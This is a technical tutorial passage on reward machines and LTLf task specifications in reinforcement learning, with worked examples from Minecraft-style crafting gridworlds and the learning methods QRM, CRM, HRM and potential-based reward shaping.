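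Suppose the first label is {`wood`}. Inside $W$, `wood` becomes true and $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory}$ stays as it is, so $W$ becomes $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory} \vee W$. Any trace that satisfies $W$ also satisfies $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory}$, so the disjunction reduces to $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory}$. In $I$, `iron` becomes false, so $I$ doesn't change. The whole formula is now $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory} \wedge I$.

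The remainder simplifies further to $I$, which is $\mathsf{F}(\text{iron} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{factory})$, because the agent must use the factory after getting iron to satisfy $I$, and that visit also satisfies $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory}$. If the first label is {`iron`}, the same reasoning leaves $W$.

With $I$ remaining, the label {`iron`} gives $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory} \vee I$, which reduces to $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory}$. The label {`factory`} then turns this into "true", and the task is complete. At any earlier stage, {`factory`} has no effect, because `wood` or `iron` is false at that step. This gives five different remainders, which are the states of the automaton:

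| Machine state | What remains | On `wood` | On `iron` | On `factory` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $W \wedge I$ | wood | iron | nothing |
| wood | $I$ | wood | both | wood |
| iron | $W$ | both | iron | iron |
| both | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory}$ | both | both | done |
| done | true | done | done | done |

An empty label never changes the state. If the translator didn't merge the equivalent remainders $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory} \wedge I$ and $I$, the automaton would track whether an agent with only wood had used the factory since getting the wood, which is irrelevant to the task. If the translator also left the matching pair for iron unmerged, the automaton would have seven states.

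To get a reward machine, the designer makes "done" terminal and gives a reward of 1 for the transition into it. If the agent gets wood, uses the factory and then gets iron, the machine moves from "nothing" to "wood", stays in "wood" during the factory visit, and moves to "both" when the agent gets iron. The reward is still 0. Another visit to the factory moves the machine to "done" and earns the 1. The agent doesn't need a separate factory visit for each material, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out.

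### Three patterns that recur in experiments

Umili and colleagues build their tasks from three patterns of LTLf formula, which they call Visit, Sequenced Visit and Global Avoidance:

| Pattern | Formula for two symbols | Machine states | Number of states for $n$ symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in any order | $\mathsf{F}a \wedge \mathsf{F}b$ | neither, $a$, $b$, both | $2^n$ |
| Visit in sequence | $\mathsf{F}(a \wedge \mathsf{F}b)$ | start, $a$ visited, done | $n+1$ |
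| Always avoid | $\mathsf{G}\neg a \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg b$ | no violation yet, violated | 2 |

In the sequence pattern, an agent that reaches $b$ before $a$ hasn't failed, but it has to return to $b$ after visiting $a$. A designer can forbid early visits by adding $\neg b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$. In the avoidance pattern, an agent that enters the "violated" state can't leave it.

A combined pattern often needs fewer states than the product of its component patterns' state counts. Visiting $a$ and $b$ while avoiding $c$ takes five states instead of eight, because every violation leads to the same state. The bridge task combines two three-state sequences and takes five states instead of nine, because both sequences end at the factory.

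Fixing the order of subtasks also affects how much reward is available. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote ten crafting tasks first as strict sequences and then with the unnecessary ordering removed. To make a bed, for instance, the agent needs grass and a plank, but it can get the grass before or after making the plank. The best achievable reward was 8% higher with the more flexible formulas.

### How large the machines get

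Any translation of the task "visit $n$ goals in any order" must produce a machine with at least $2^n$ states. Suppose two traces have visited different sets of goals, and goal $p$ is in the first set but not the second. Extend both traces with visits to every goal that the first one lacks. The first trace completes the task, but the second still lacks $p$, so the machine must have been in different states before the extension. The same argument applies to every pair of sets, so each of the $2^n$ sets needs its own state, while the formula grows by only one short term per goal.

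The worst case is much larger. Camacho and colleagues describe the translation of LTLf as double-exponential in the size of the formula, and progression shows how such growth can arise. Every remainder of the bridge formula combines the three parts $W$, $I$ and $\mathsf{F}\,\text{factory}$ using "and" and "or". Three true-or-false parts have $2^3 = 8$ possible settings, so a combination can depend on them in at most $2^8 = 256$ ways, of which the bridge task uses only five. With five parts, the same bound is over four billion.

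Typical tasks stay far below the bound. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that the number of subtasks can grow exponentially with formula length, but their ten crafting tasks produced only 27 distinct formulas when written as strict sequences and 34 with the freer ordering, counting the original tasks and all their remainders. Camacho and colleagues say that translation tools such as Spot work well in practice.

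Translation can still be too slow when an agent trains on thousands of tasks. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) couldn't translate formulas during training, so they prepared the automata for 10,000 of them in advance. Their gridworld training tasks combine up to four sequences of up to five steps each, which allows up to $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations of progress. Some of their test tasks combine twelve sequences, which allows up to about two billion combinations. The agent can still attempt these tasks because at test time it only progresses the formula along its own trace, without building the automaton.

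Another way to save work is to write the task in terms of the past. For the bridge, the formula could be "the agent is at the factory now, and at some earlier time it got wood, and at some earlier time it got iron". *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that the past-time version of LTLf can express the same tasks and makes the automaton exponentially faster to compute. However, converting an existing LTLf formula is slow, so designers have to write in the past-time language from the start to get this speedup.

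### Tasks that no finite trace can confirm

"Always avoid zombies", or $\mathsf{G}\neg\text{zombie}$, is another of Camacho and colleagues' examples. The formula progresses to itself at each step without a zombie and to false at a step with one. It never progresses to true, because the agent might still meet a zombie on the next step, so a finite trace can refute the formula but can't confirm it.

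A good prefix is a finite trace that guarantees the formula, whatever happens afterwards, and a bad prefix is one that rules it out. A formula is co-safe if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, and safe if every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix. The bridge formula is co-safe and has no bad prefixes, since the agent can always go back for what it lacks. $\mathsf{G}\neg\text{zombie}$ is safe. $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a$ is neither, because any finite trace can be followed by infinitely many visits to $a$ or by none.

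A designer can ensure a formula is co-safe by using no temporal operators other than next, until and eventually, and by putting "not" only directly in front of symbols. Such formulas can express many practical instructions. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses co-safe LTL for robot instructions such as approaching a bucket, grasping its handle and lifting it onto a table.

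Avoidance becomes co-safe if it lasts only until the task is finished. Pannacci and colleagues give the example of reaching an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava:

$$\neg\text{lava}\,\mathsf{U}\,\big(\text{egg} \wedge (\neg\text{lava}\,\mathsf{U}\,(\text{pickaxe} \wedge (\neg\text{lava}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{door})))\big)$$

Once the agent reaches the door, it may walk on lava. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same construction to keep an agent in a shelter at night. They replace each $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ in a crafting task with $(\text{night} \to \text{shelter})\,\mathsf{U}\,(\varphi \wedge (\text{night} \to \text{shelter}))$. If the agent is outside at night before it finishes, the formula becomes false.

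Pannacci and colleagues give the agent $+1$ when its trace becomes a good prefix, $-1$ when it becomes a bad prefix and 0 otherwise. The episode ends in the first two cases. They build the reward machine from the automaton for the good prefixes. Its accepting states output $+1$, states that cannot reach an accepting state output $-1$, and all others output 0. In the lava task, the agent can therefore fail at any of three stages, with the same penalty each time. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) get the same three values without an automaton, by checking whether the formula has progressed to true or false.

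The $-1$ for failure can change the best behaviour. Suppose the only route to the door succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends in lava. Without discounting, the expected reward of an attempt is 0.4 if failure earns 0. If failure earns $-1$, the expected reward is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the agent does better by never trying.

When episodes have a fixed length, researchers can also wait until the end of the episode to decide whether a formula is satisfied. In *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022), an agent with the task $\mathsf{G}\neg\text{lake}$ gets a positive reward if it hasn't entered the lake by the end. This matches the meaning of "always" in LTLf, but an agent whose only task is avoidance can then earn the reward by standing still.

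*Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that formulas can be translated between LTL over finite traces (LTLf) and co-safe LTL with only a polynomial increase in length. For example, if we add a symbol `end` that becomes true when the episode is over, "always avoid the lake" becomes $\neg\text{lake}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{end}$, which is co-safe.

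### Where the two formalisms part

An LTLf formula is either true or false of a trace, whereas a reward machine can give 1 for one outcome and 0.5 for another. Camacho and colleagues' weighted lists of formulas can do much the same by giving each formula its own reward. But those rewards are constants, so unlike a general reward machine, a list can't express a penalty that varies with the force on a robot's joints.

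LTLf also can't express parity conditions, such as leaving through an exit after an even number of visits to A. A reward machine needs only two non-terminal states for this. If A is true at every step, the parity of the visits alternates as the trace gets longer, but any given LTLf formula has the same truth value on all such traces beyond some length. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore propose LDLf, which adds the power of regular expressions and can describe everything a finite automaton can, with essentially no extra computation. They consider it as intuitive as LTLf, but Camacho and colleagues find its syntax less intuitive. None of these languages can count without a limit.

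LTL over infinite traces goes beyond reward machines in a different way. Progression can't track $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a$, because the remainder is always $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a$, whether or not the agent has just visited $a$. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks a second formula, $\mathsf{F}a$, alongside it. Each time $\mathsf{F}a$ progresses to true, the automaton emits a signal and resets this second formula to $\mathsf{F}a$. The trace satisfies $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a$ if and only if the automaton emits infinitely many signals.

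Their automata are limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often. They may also make one jump that their input doesn't determine. This helps with tasks like $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,\text{yellow}$, where the agent must eventually enter a yellow zone and stay there forever. The agent can't tell from a finite trace when "forever" has begun, so it gets an extra action to commit to staying. Abate and colleagues build only the parts of the automaton that the agent reaches, so they also avoid the computation needed for a full translation.

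The signals can serve as rewards, much like those a reward machine gives for each lap of a patrol. However, maximizing discounted reward doesn't guarantee satisfying the formula. Suppose one route visits $a$ at steps 0, 1 and 2 and then traps the agent, while another visits $a$ every ten steps forever, starting at step 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first route's discounted reward is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ and the second's is only about 0.54, although only the second satisfies $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a$. Abate and colleagues note that correcting this bias requires a more sophisticated objective than the plain discounted sum.

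## The Minecraft-style gridworld and its tasks

The plank and bridge tasks come from a two-dimensional crafting game. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) modelled the game loosely on Minecraft and trained agents on ten tasks in it. Other researchers have since changed the game a great deal but often still call it Minecraft, so two papers that report results on a "Minecraft gridworld" may have used quite different environments.

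### How crafting works

The grid contains raw materials such as wood, grass and iron, and three kinds of workshop: a toolshed, a workbench and a factory. To interact with an object, the agent faces it and takes the `USE` action. Using a raw material adds it to the agent's inventory. Using a workshop combines or transforms what the agent is carrying. For example, wood becomes a plank at the toolshed and a stick at the workbench.

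Some goals are in places that the agent can't reach at first. In one example, a gold nugget lies across water, so the agent has to collect wood and iron, turn them into a bridge and use the bridge to cross. (A figure caption in the paper has the agent build the bridge at a workbench, but the paper's task list sends it to the factory, as later papers do.)

The agent gets a reward only when it finishes the whole task. Researchers call this a sparse reward, whereas a dense reward is also given for progress along the way. Andreas and colleagues report that on tasks with four or five stages, an agent that begins by acting at random almost never gets the reward.

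The agent observes features of the current state. In *CraftEnv*, a later program based on the original code, these features are the type of object in each cell of a 5×5 window around the agent, plus the agent's inventory. CraftEnv's recipes also differ slightly from the original ones, since planks are made at the workbench.

Andreas and colleagues include the inventory in the state, so they can define each task's reward as a function of the current state alone, which makes the original tasks Markovian. Later papers make the reward for the same tasks depend on past events that the state doesn't record.

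### Policy sketches

A policy sketch is a list of named subtasks, such as "get wood, use toolshed". The agent receives no definitions of the names and no signal when it completes a subtask. The only information it receives is that a name such as "get wood" refers to the same behaviour in every sketch.

For each name $b$, the agent has a separate neural network, the subpolicy $\pi_b$, which chooses either an ordinary action or a special `STOP` action. To make a plank, the agent runs the "get wood" network until that network chooses `STOP`, and then runs the "use toolshed" network. It learns everything, including when to stop, from the reward at the end. After each batch of $D$ steps, it updates the parameters $\theta_b$ of each subpolicy:

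$$\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b + \frac{\alpha}{D}\sum_i \nabla \log \pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)\,\big(q_i - c_\tau(s_i)\big)$$

The sum covers the steps where subpolicy $b$ was in control. $q_i$ is the discounted reward that followed step $i$, and $c_\tau(s_i)$ is a prediction of that reward for the current task $\tau$. The update makes action $a_i$ more likely in state $s_i$ if the agent did better than predicted, and less likely if it did worse. The agent needs a separate predictor for each task because the same state can be close to the reward in one task and far from it in another. An agent standing next to wood, for example, is nearly done if the task is to make a plank but far from done if the task is to get a gem.

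Training starts with the two-step tasks. Longer ones join once the average reward on every current task reaches 0.8.

The main comparison was with a "joint" agent, a single network that received the environment features and a representation of the whole sketch. After training, the modular agent completed 89% of tasks, the joint agent 49%, and an agent with a separate network for each task 44%.

The researchers then trained agents without the bed and axe tasks and tested them on those two. Given the new sketches and no further training, the modular agent succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 1% for the joint agent. The 77% is weaker evidence about new combinations of subtasks than it seems, because the axe sketch is identical to the first four steps of the gem sketch, which was in the training set. The modular design still clearly helped, since the joint agent had also trained on the gem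 task. In a third test, the modular agent had to discover the right sequence of subpolicies without a sketch, and it succeeded 76% of the time.

These results predate reward machines by a year. Unlike reward machines, sketches don't need a labelling function, because nothing has to detect when the agent gets wood. But a sketch, like an option, only describes how to do a task, so the reward has to be defined separately.

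### The ten tasks

When Toro Icarte and colleagues rewrote the ten sketches as reward machines, they dropped the unnecessary orderings, as they had with the formulas. The last two columns of the table below follow from their descriptions, and the number of machine states includes the terminal state.

| Task | Order in the sketch | What the reward machine relaxes | Possible orders | Machine states |
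|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make plank | wood, toolshed | nothing | 1 | 3 |
| Make stick | wood, workbench | nothing | 1 | 3 |
| Make cloth | grass, factory | nothing | 1 | 3 |
| Make rope | grass, toolshed | nothing | 1 | 3 |
| Make bridge | iron, wood, factory | iron and wood in either order | 2 | 5 |
| Make bed | wood, toolshed, grass, workbench | grass at any time before the workbench | 3 | 7 |
| Make axe | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed | iron at any time before the toolshed | 3 | 7 |
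| Make shears | wood, workbench, iron, workbench | iron at any time before the final workbench visit | 3 | 7 |
| Get gold | iron, wood, factory, use bridge | iron and wood in either order | 2 | 6 |
| Get gem | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed, use axe | iron at any time before the toolshed | 3 | 8 |

The longer tasks contain shorter ones. The first two steps of the axe task make a stick, which the agent then combines with iron at the toolshed. The agent can get the iron at any point before that. Shears need the same stick and iron but a different workshop. The gold task starts by making a bridge and the gem task by making an axe. Altogether, the ten machines allow 20 orderings of the steps, while the ten sketches allow one each.

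The shears task is easy to get wrong in temporal logic. Suppose a designer writes

$$\mathsf{F}(\text{wood} \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{workbench} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{workbench})) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}(\text{iron} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{workbench})$$

A single step at the workbench satisfies both mentions of `workbench` in the first part, because "eventually" includes the present. An agent that gets wood and iron and visits the workbench once would earn the reward without first making a stick. The machine for this formula would have five states, like the one for the bridge. Replacing the inner $\mathsf{F}\,\text{workbench}$ with $\mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,\text{workbench}$ requires a second step at the workbench and brings the machine back to seven states.

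The reward machines also track only which events have happened, not what the agent is carrying. Toro Icarte and colleagues place no restrictions on what else happens between the listed events. If the agent gets wood, uses the toolshed and then uses the workbench, the machine for "make stick" gives the full reward, even though in the original game the toolshed would already have turned that wood into a plank.

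### The machine for getting a gem

"Get gem" has the largest machine of the ten, with eight states. Before the agent makes the axe, the machine has to record both how far the agent has got with the stick (no wood, wood or stick) and whether the agent has iron, which takes $3 \times 2 = 6$ states. The other two states are "axe" and "done".

| Machine state | Events that change it |
|---|---|
| nothing | `wood` → wood; `iron` → iron |
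| wood | `workbench` → stick; `iron` → wood and iron |
| stick | `iron` → stick and iron |
| iron | `wood` → wood and iron |
| wood and iron | `workbench` → stick and iron |
| stick and iron | `toolshed` → axe |
| axe | `use axe` → done, with a reward of 1 |
| done | none, because the episode has ended |

Events not in the table don't change the state. For example, visiting the toolshed with a stick but no iron has no effect. To go from "nothing" to "stick and iron", the agent can get the iron before the wood, between the wood and the workbench, or after the workbench. A sketch must specify one of these orders, and the original sketch uses the last order.

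How much this matters depends on the map. Suppose the agent starts at the end of a corridor, with iron 2 cells away, wood 5, the workbench 8, the toolshed 10 and the place to use the axe 12. With the reward machine, it can collect everything on the way and finish in 12 moves. With the sketch's order, it has to go to the workbench and come back for the iron before walking to the toolshed, so it finishes in 24 moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward of 1 is worth, at the start, about 0.31 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

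A sketch that put the iron first would solve the problem on this map, but if the wood were 2 cells away, the workbench 5 and the iron 8, it would take 24 moves and the original sketch 12. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their agents on ten randomly generated maps, and no single order is likely to be best on all of them. The reward machine is the same for every map, and the agent learns which route is shortest.

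### Several environments with one name

These gridworlds borrow Minecraft's items and, in some cases, its crafting, but not its huge 3D world made of blocks. The open-world task in Craftium, a platform for building 3D environments, is much closer to the game. Its observations are colour images, and its 18 actions include jumping, digging and placing blocks.

Even among the gridworlds, the differences are large:

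| Version | Grid | What the agent observes | Symbols | Layout | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas and colleagues | size not stated | features of the current state | subtask names, with no detector | raw materials scattered around the map | ten sketches |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | size not stated | a symbolic state that fits in a Q-table | events such as getting wood or using the factory | ten random maps | the same ten, with freer orders |
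| Camacho and colleagues | size not stated | a symbolic state | the same kind of events, plus night, shelter and zombies | not specified for the examples | example formulas; experiments on the ten tasks only |
| Umili and colleagues | smaller than 7×7 | coordinates, or a 64×64 colour image | pickaxe, gem, door, lava, empty cell | fixed | eight formulas |
| Pannacci and colleagues | 7×7, with edges that wrap around | a 56×56 colour image centred on the agent | pickaxe, lava, door, apple, egg | redrawn every episode | 10,000 training formulas, plus longer test formulas |

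The last two versions have no crafting. A symbol becomes true when the agent enters a cell with the corresponding item. The agent can visit the pickaxe's cell, for example, but can't use the pickaxe.

In the versions with symbolic states, a program detects events and passes them to the reward machine. Experiments with these versions can test how well an agent learns long tasks from sparse rewards, and learning methods that exploit the reward machine have a large advantage in them. These experiments can't test whether an agent could recognise wood or a factory for itself.

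The zombie version would be the hardest for a grounder, the network that stands in for an unknown labelling function. Whether a zombie is near depends on the cells around the agent, and whether it is night doesn't depend on the agent's position. Several symbols can also be true together, as when the agent is in the shelter at night, so a grounder that picks exactly one symbol per step would need a separate symbol for every combination. Camacho and colleagues used zombies and night only to illustrate what formulas can express. In another of their examples, the agent must fill a bag with gems, deliver them to the shed, get an empty bag and start again. A reward machine could represent this task as a loop of two states, "filling" and "delivering", if the vocabulary included a symbol for a full bag.

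Umili and colleagues make the agent learn the symbols, but they keep the items in the same cells throughout. The grid is smaller than 7×7, so the agent has fewer than 49 possible positions, and each position always gives the same image. A grounder can therefore memorise which image goes with which symbol without learning what a pickaxe looks like. In the coordinate version it has to memorise, because a pair of coordinates contains no information about the item in that cell. If someone moved the pickaxe after training, the coordinate grounder would keep reporting it in the old cell. The environment can still test whether an agent can work out from rewards which position goes with which symbol, which is difficult because the rewards don't identify the symbols directly.

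Pannacci and colleagues redraw the layout for every episode to prevent memorisation. They note that with a fixed layout, learning the symbols would be trivial because it would only require recognising one image for each. Each of their five items occupies two of the 49 cells, which allows more than 900 trillion layouts. The grounder therefore has to recognise the items, and the policy can't rely on an item being in a particular place.

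The recognition problem is still simple. Each item always has the same icon, which is only 8 by 8 pixels in the agent's images. The image is centred on the agent, so the cell that determines the current symbol is always in the middle. A grounder that does well here has learned to distinguish a handful of small pictures, which is much easier than recognising objects in photographs or in the real game. Pannacci and colleagues suggest future tests with noisy observations and with symbols that depend on more than the agent's location.

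Navigation is easy as well. The edges wrap around, so no cell is more than six moves from any other. The agent can go to whichever copy of an item is nearer, and no walls or water block its way, although some tasks forbid stepping on a particular item. The tasks are hard mostly because they are long. Some test formulas contain sequences of 15 items, three times the longest sequence in training and far longer than anything in the original crafting game.

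## Learning a fixed set of tasks with reward machines

The reward machine for "make bridge" defines what earns a reward, but the agent still has to learn a route to the wood, the iron and the factory. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe four methods: Q-learning on the cross-product, counterfactual experience, a hierarchy of options, and reward shaping. In all four, the agent has a copy of the machine and knows the machine's current state, and the labelling function is always correct.

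### Q-learning on the cross-product

The simplest method is ordinary Q-learning with a larger table, which has an entry $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ for every combination of environment state, machine state and action. After each step, the machine outputs the reward $r$ and moves to its next state $u'$, and the agent updates $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',u',a')$.

This method finds an optimal policy in the limit, but it uses the machine only as memory. On the bridge task, the agent gets no reward until it happens to get wood and iron and then use the factory in a single episode. If all entries start at 0, the table doesn't change until then.

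### Learning from steps that earned nothing

An agent with a copy of the machine can also work out what a step would have earned in any other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method "counterfactual experiences for reward machines", or CRM. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$ with label $\sigma$, CRM creates one training example for every non-terminal machine state $\bar u$. The example keeps $s$, $a$ and $s'$ from the real step. Its reward is the output of the function $\delta_r(\bar u)$ for that step, and its next machine state is $\delta_u(\bar u, \sigma)$. CRM then makes one Q-learning update with each example. This adds two lines of code to the cross-product method.

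Suppose an agent that has collected nothing steps right onto the factory's cell. All entries start at 0, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The label is {`factory`}, and CRM makes four updates to the entries for "go right from the cell beside the factory":

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (the real one) | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wood | wood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
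| iron | iron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | done | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent has received no reward, but it has learned what to do at this spot once it has both materials. If it later walks from two cells away to the cell beside the factory, still carrying nothing, the "both" entry for that move rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The value of the factory thus spreads across the map for the state "both". Once that value reaches the iron's cell, any step onto the iron also raises the "wood" entry for that step, because iron moves the machine from "wood" to "both". The agent can therefore learn much of the route before it has built a bridge.

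The idea first appeared in 2018 as Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), in which Toro Icarte and colleagues gave each machine state its own Q-function. When Q-values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates, because one large table is equivalent to a smaller one for each machine state.

QRM and CRM differ when a neural network replaces the table. A deep Q-network takes the state as input, outputs an estimate for each action, and trains on random samples of stored past steps. QRM needs a separate network for each machine state, while CRM needs only one, which takes the machine state as an extra input. CRM adds its counterfactual examples to the stored steps. In a test where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls, the two methods performed about equally well, but CRM's network had three layers of 1,024 units while each of QRM's had six layers of 64.

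Other researchers have extended the method. *About Time* applies it to machines with clocks by calculating the reward a step would have earned at other clock readings, and reports higher returns in two small test environments. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines it with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as if the place the agent reached had been its goal. For an automaton with $|Q|$ states, the combination produces $2|Q|$ artificial attempts for each real one.

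### One step trains every task

QRM takes a list of reward machines as input. The agent works on one task per episode, in list order. After every step, it updates the Q-functions for every state of every machine on the list, including those for tasks it isn't working on. In the 2018 paper's example, an agent on patrol walks into the office. This doesn't change the patrol machine's state, but the agent learns from the same step how to reach the office for its delivery tasks.

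The ten crafting machines have 42 non-terminal states between them, so each step leads to 42 updates. Suppose the agent steps onto the factory while trying to make shears, a task that doesn't involve the factory. In three of the 42 cases, the machine changes state:

- In "make cloth", the state "grass fetched" moves to "done" and earns 1.
- In "make bridge", the state "both" moves to "done" and earns 1.
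- In "get gold", the state "both" moves on to the state where the agent has a bridge to use.

In the other 39 cases the machine stays in the same state, but the update can still improve the agent's estimate of how good its new position is.

Reward machines are multi-task in the sense that the agent learns several tasks from the same steps. The designer lists the tasks in advance, and they all use the same environment and symbols. Each task still has its own policy, so an agent with wood and iron stores the same route to the factory twice, once for the bridge machine and once for the gold machine. In policy sketches, by contrast, every task that mentions "get wood" uses the same subpolicy. A machine added after training would start with an empty table, so tasks not seen in training need other methods.

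If there are so many Q-functions that updating them all at each step is too slow, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest updating a random subset.

### Why the policies are still optimal

The agent can safely learn from counterfactual examples, even though they describe states that the machine wasn't in, because the machine state doesn't affect where an action takes the agent. If the machine had been in "both" when the agent stepped right, the probability of reaching $s'$ would still have been $p(s'|s,a)$. The reward and the next machine state then follow with certainty. Each counterfactual example is therefore a fair sample from the cross-product, just like a real one.

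Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof allows steps to start anywhere and several Q-table entries to change at once, so it applies directly to QRM. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that when there are several tasks, each task's updates are exactly those Q-learning would make on that task's cross-product. QRM therefore converges to an optimal policy for every task on the list, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

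The proof does not establish how fast the agent learns. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) bounds the regret of a different kind of learner, which estimates the transition probabilities. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with an optimal policy. The leading part of these bounds adds a term for the size of the environment to a term for the size of the machine. Standard bounds for a learner that treated the cross-product as one big MDP would depend on the two sizes multiplied together.

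The argument fails if progress on the task changes the environment in a way that the state doesn't record. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, give the example of boxes that disappear when the agent collects them. After taking box 1, the agent may enter the same cell again and find nothing. For the machine state "no boxes yet", CRM would then falsely record that entering this cell doesn't collect a box. CRM can still be used for machine states after the collection, but the agent gets fewer extra examples as it progresses. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) handles a related case, where the automaton's state changes the transition probabilities, by reusing a step only for automaton states with the same probabilities.

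### One option for each edge

In the third method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), the agent learns an option for each pair of connected machine states $\langle u, u_t \rangle$, with the goal of moving the machine from $u$ to $u_t$. The option can start anywhere while the machine is in $u$, and it stops when the machine changes state or the episode ends. The bridge machine has five such options: wood first, iron first, iron after wood, wood after iron, and the factory.

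An option's policy trains on the machine's normal reward, plus $r^+$ if the machine moves to $u_t$ or $r^-$ if it moves to some other state. In the gridworld experiments, $r^+$ was 1 and $r^-$ was 0. As in CRM, every real step updates all the options.

A high-level policy chooses which option to run next, based on the agent's position and the machine state. It learns by Q-learning from the machine's own rewards and treats each option as one long action. If an option runs for $k$ steps, the target is the discounted reward collected during those steps plus $\gamma^k$ times the value of the best next option. At the start of the bridge task, this policy can learn to fetch whichever material is better to get first from the agent's position.

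HRM often learns quickly because each option has a short-term goal with its own bonus. But every option tries to finish as soon as possible, whatever comes next. Take the office with two coffee stations, and suppose that the distances are as follows:

| Route | Moves to the coffee | Moves from there to the office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer station | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Farther station | 5 | 4 | 9 |

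With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonus for getting coffee is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the nearer station and $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ at the farther one, so the option learns to go to the nearer one. But the reward for the whole task is worth only $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$ through the nearer station, compared with $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ through the farther one. More training doesn't correct this, and neither can the high-level policy, because "get coffee" is a single option and the policy can't choose which station it uses.

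A method like this can guarantee only the best policy among those that choose between the given options. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) proves convergence to such policies for related algorithms, including on hierarchies of reward machines.

Two tests with the six-jointed running robot show when each method performs better. In the first, the robot ran back and forth between two points, and after training it completed about nine laps per episode with CRM and about six with HRM. The CRM robot learned to slow down before each turning point, while the HRM robot reached it at full speed and overshot.

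In the second test, the robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, and only the fifth earned the large reward. HRM did best because its options earned a bonus at every marker and running straight on was nearly optimal. CRM was unreliable because it helps when a step that is useless in the current machine state would have earned something in another state, and no step before the last marker would have done so.

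### Shaping the reward

The fourth method gives the agent extra rewards along the way. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the extras instead of doing the task. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by assigning a number $\Phi$, called a potential, to every state and changing the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically from a simple reward machine. They treat the machine as a tiny decision problem of its own, in which the agent can make any symbols true in a single step. Value iteration then finds the value of each machine state. It starts with $v(u) = 0$ everywhere and repeats this update until nothing changes:

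$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_\sigma \big[\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\big]$$

For the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, $v(u_1) = 1$, because delivering the coffee earns 1 immediately, and $v(u_0) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Terminal states have value 0. The potential is the negative of the value, so $\Phi(u_0) = -0.9$ and $\Phi(u_1) = -1$. This gives the following rewards:

| Event | Original reward | Extra | Shaped reward |
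|---|---|---|---|
| Still no coffee | 0 | $0.9(-0.9) + 0.9$ | 0.09 |
| Gets coffee | 0 | $0.9(-1) + 0.9$ | 0 |
| Breaks a decoration before getting coffee | 0 | $0 + 0.9$ | 0.9 |
| Still carrying coffee | 0 | $0.9(-1) + 1$ | 0.1 |
| Breaks a decoration while carrying coffee | 0 | $0 + 1$ | 1 |
| Delivers coffee | 1 | $0 + 1$ | 2 |

Oddly, breaking a decoration now earns 0.9 or 1, far more than carrying on for another step. It does no harm to the optimal policies because the extras in an episode always add up to the same amount. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

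$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0)$$

$\Phi(u_T)$ is 0 if the episode ends, and $\gamma^T$ shrinks to 0 if it never does, so the discounted extra rewards always total $-\Phi(u_0) = 0.9$. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9 immediately. An agent that wanders forever without coffee gets 0.09 per step, for a discounted total of $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$. An agent that gets coffee on its first step and delivers it on its second gets $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which is the same 0.9 plus the 0.9 that the delivery earned without shaping. Every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

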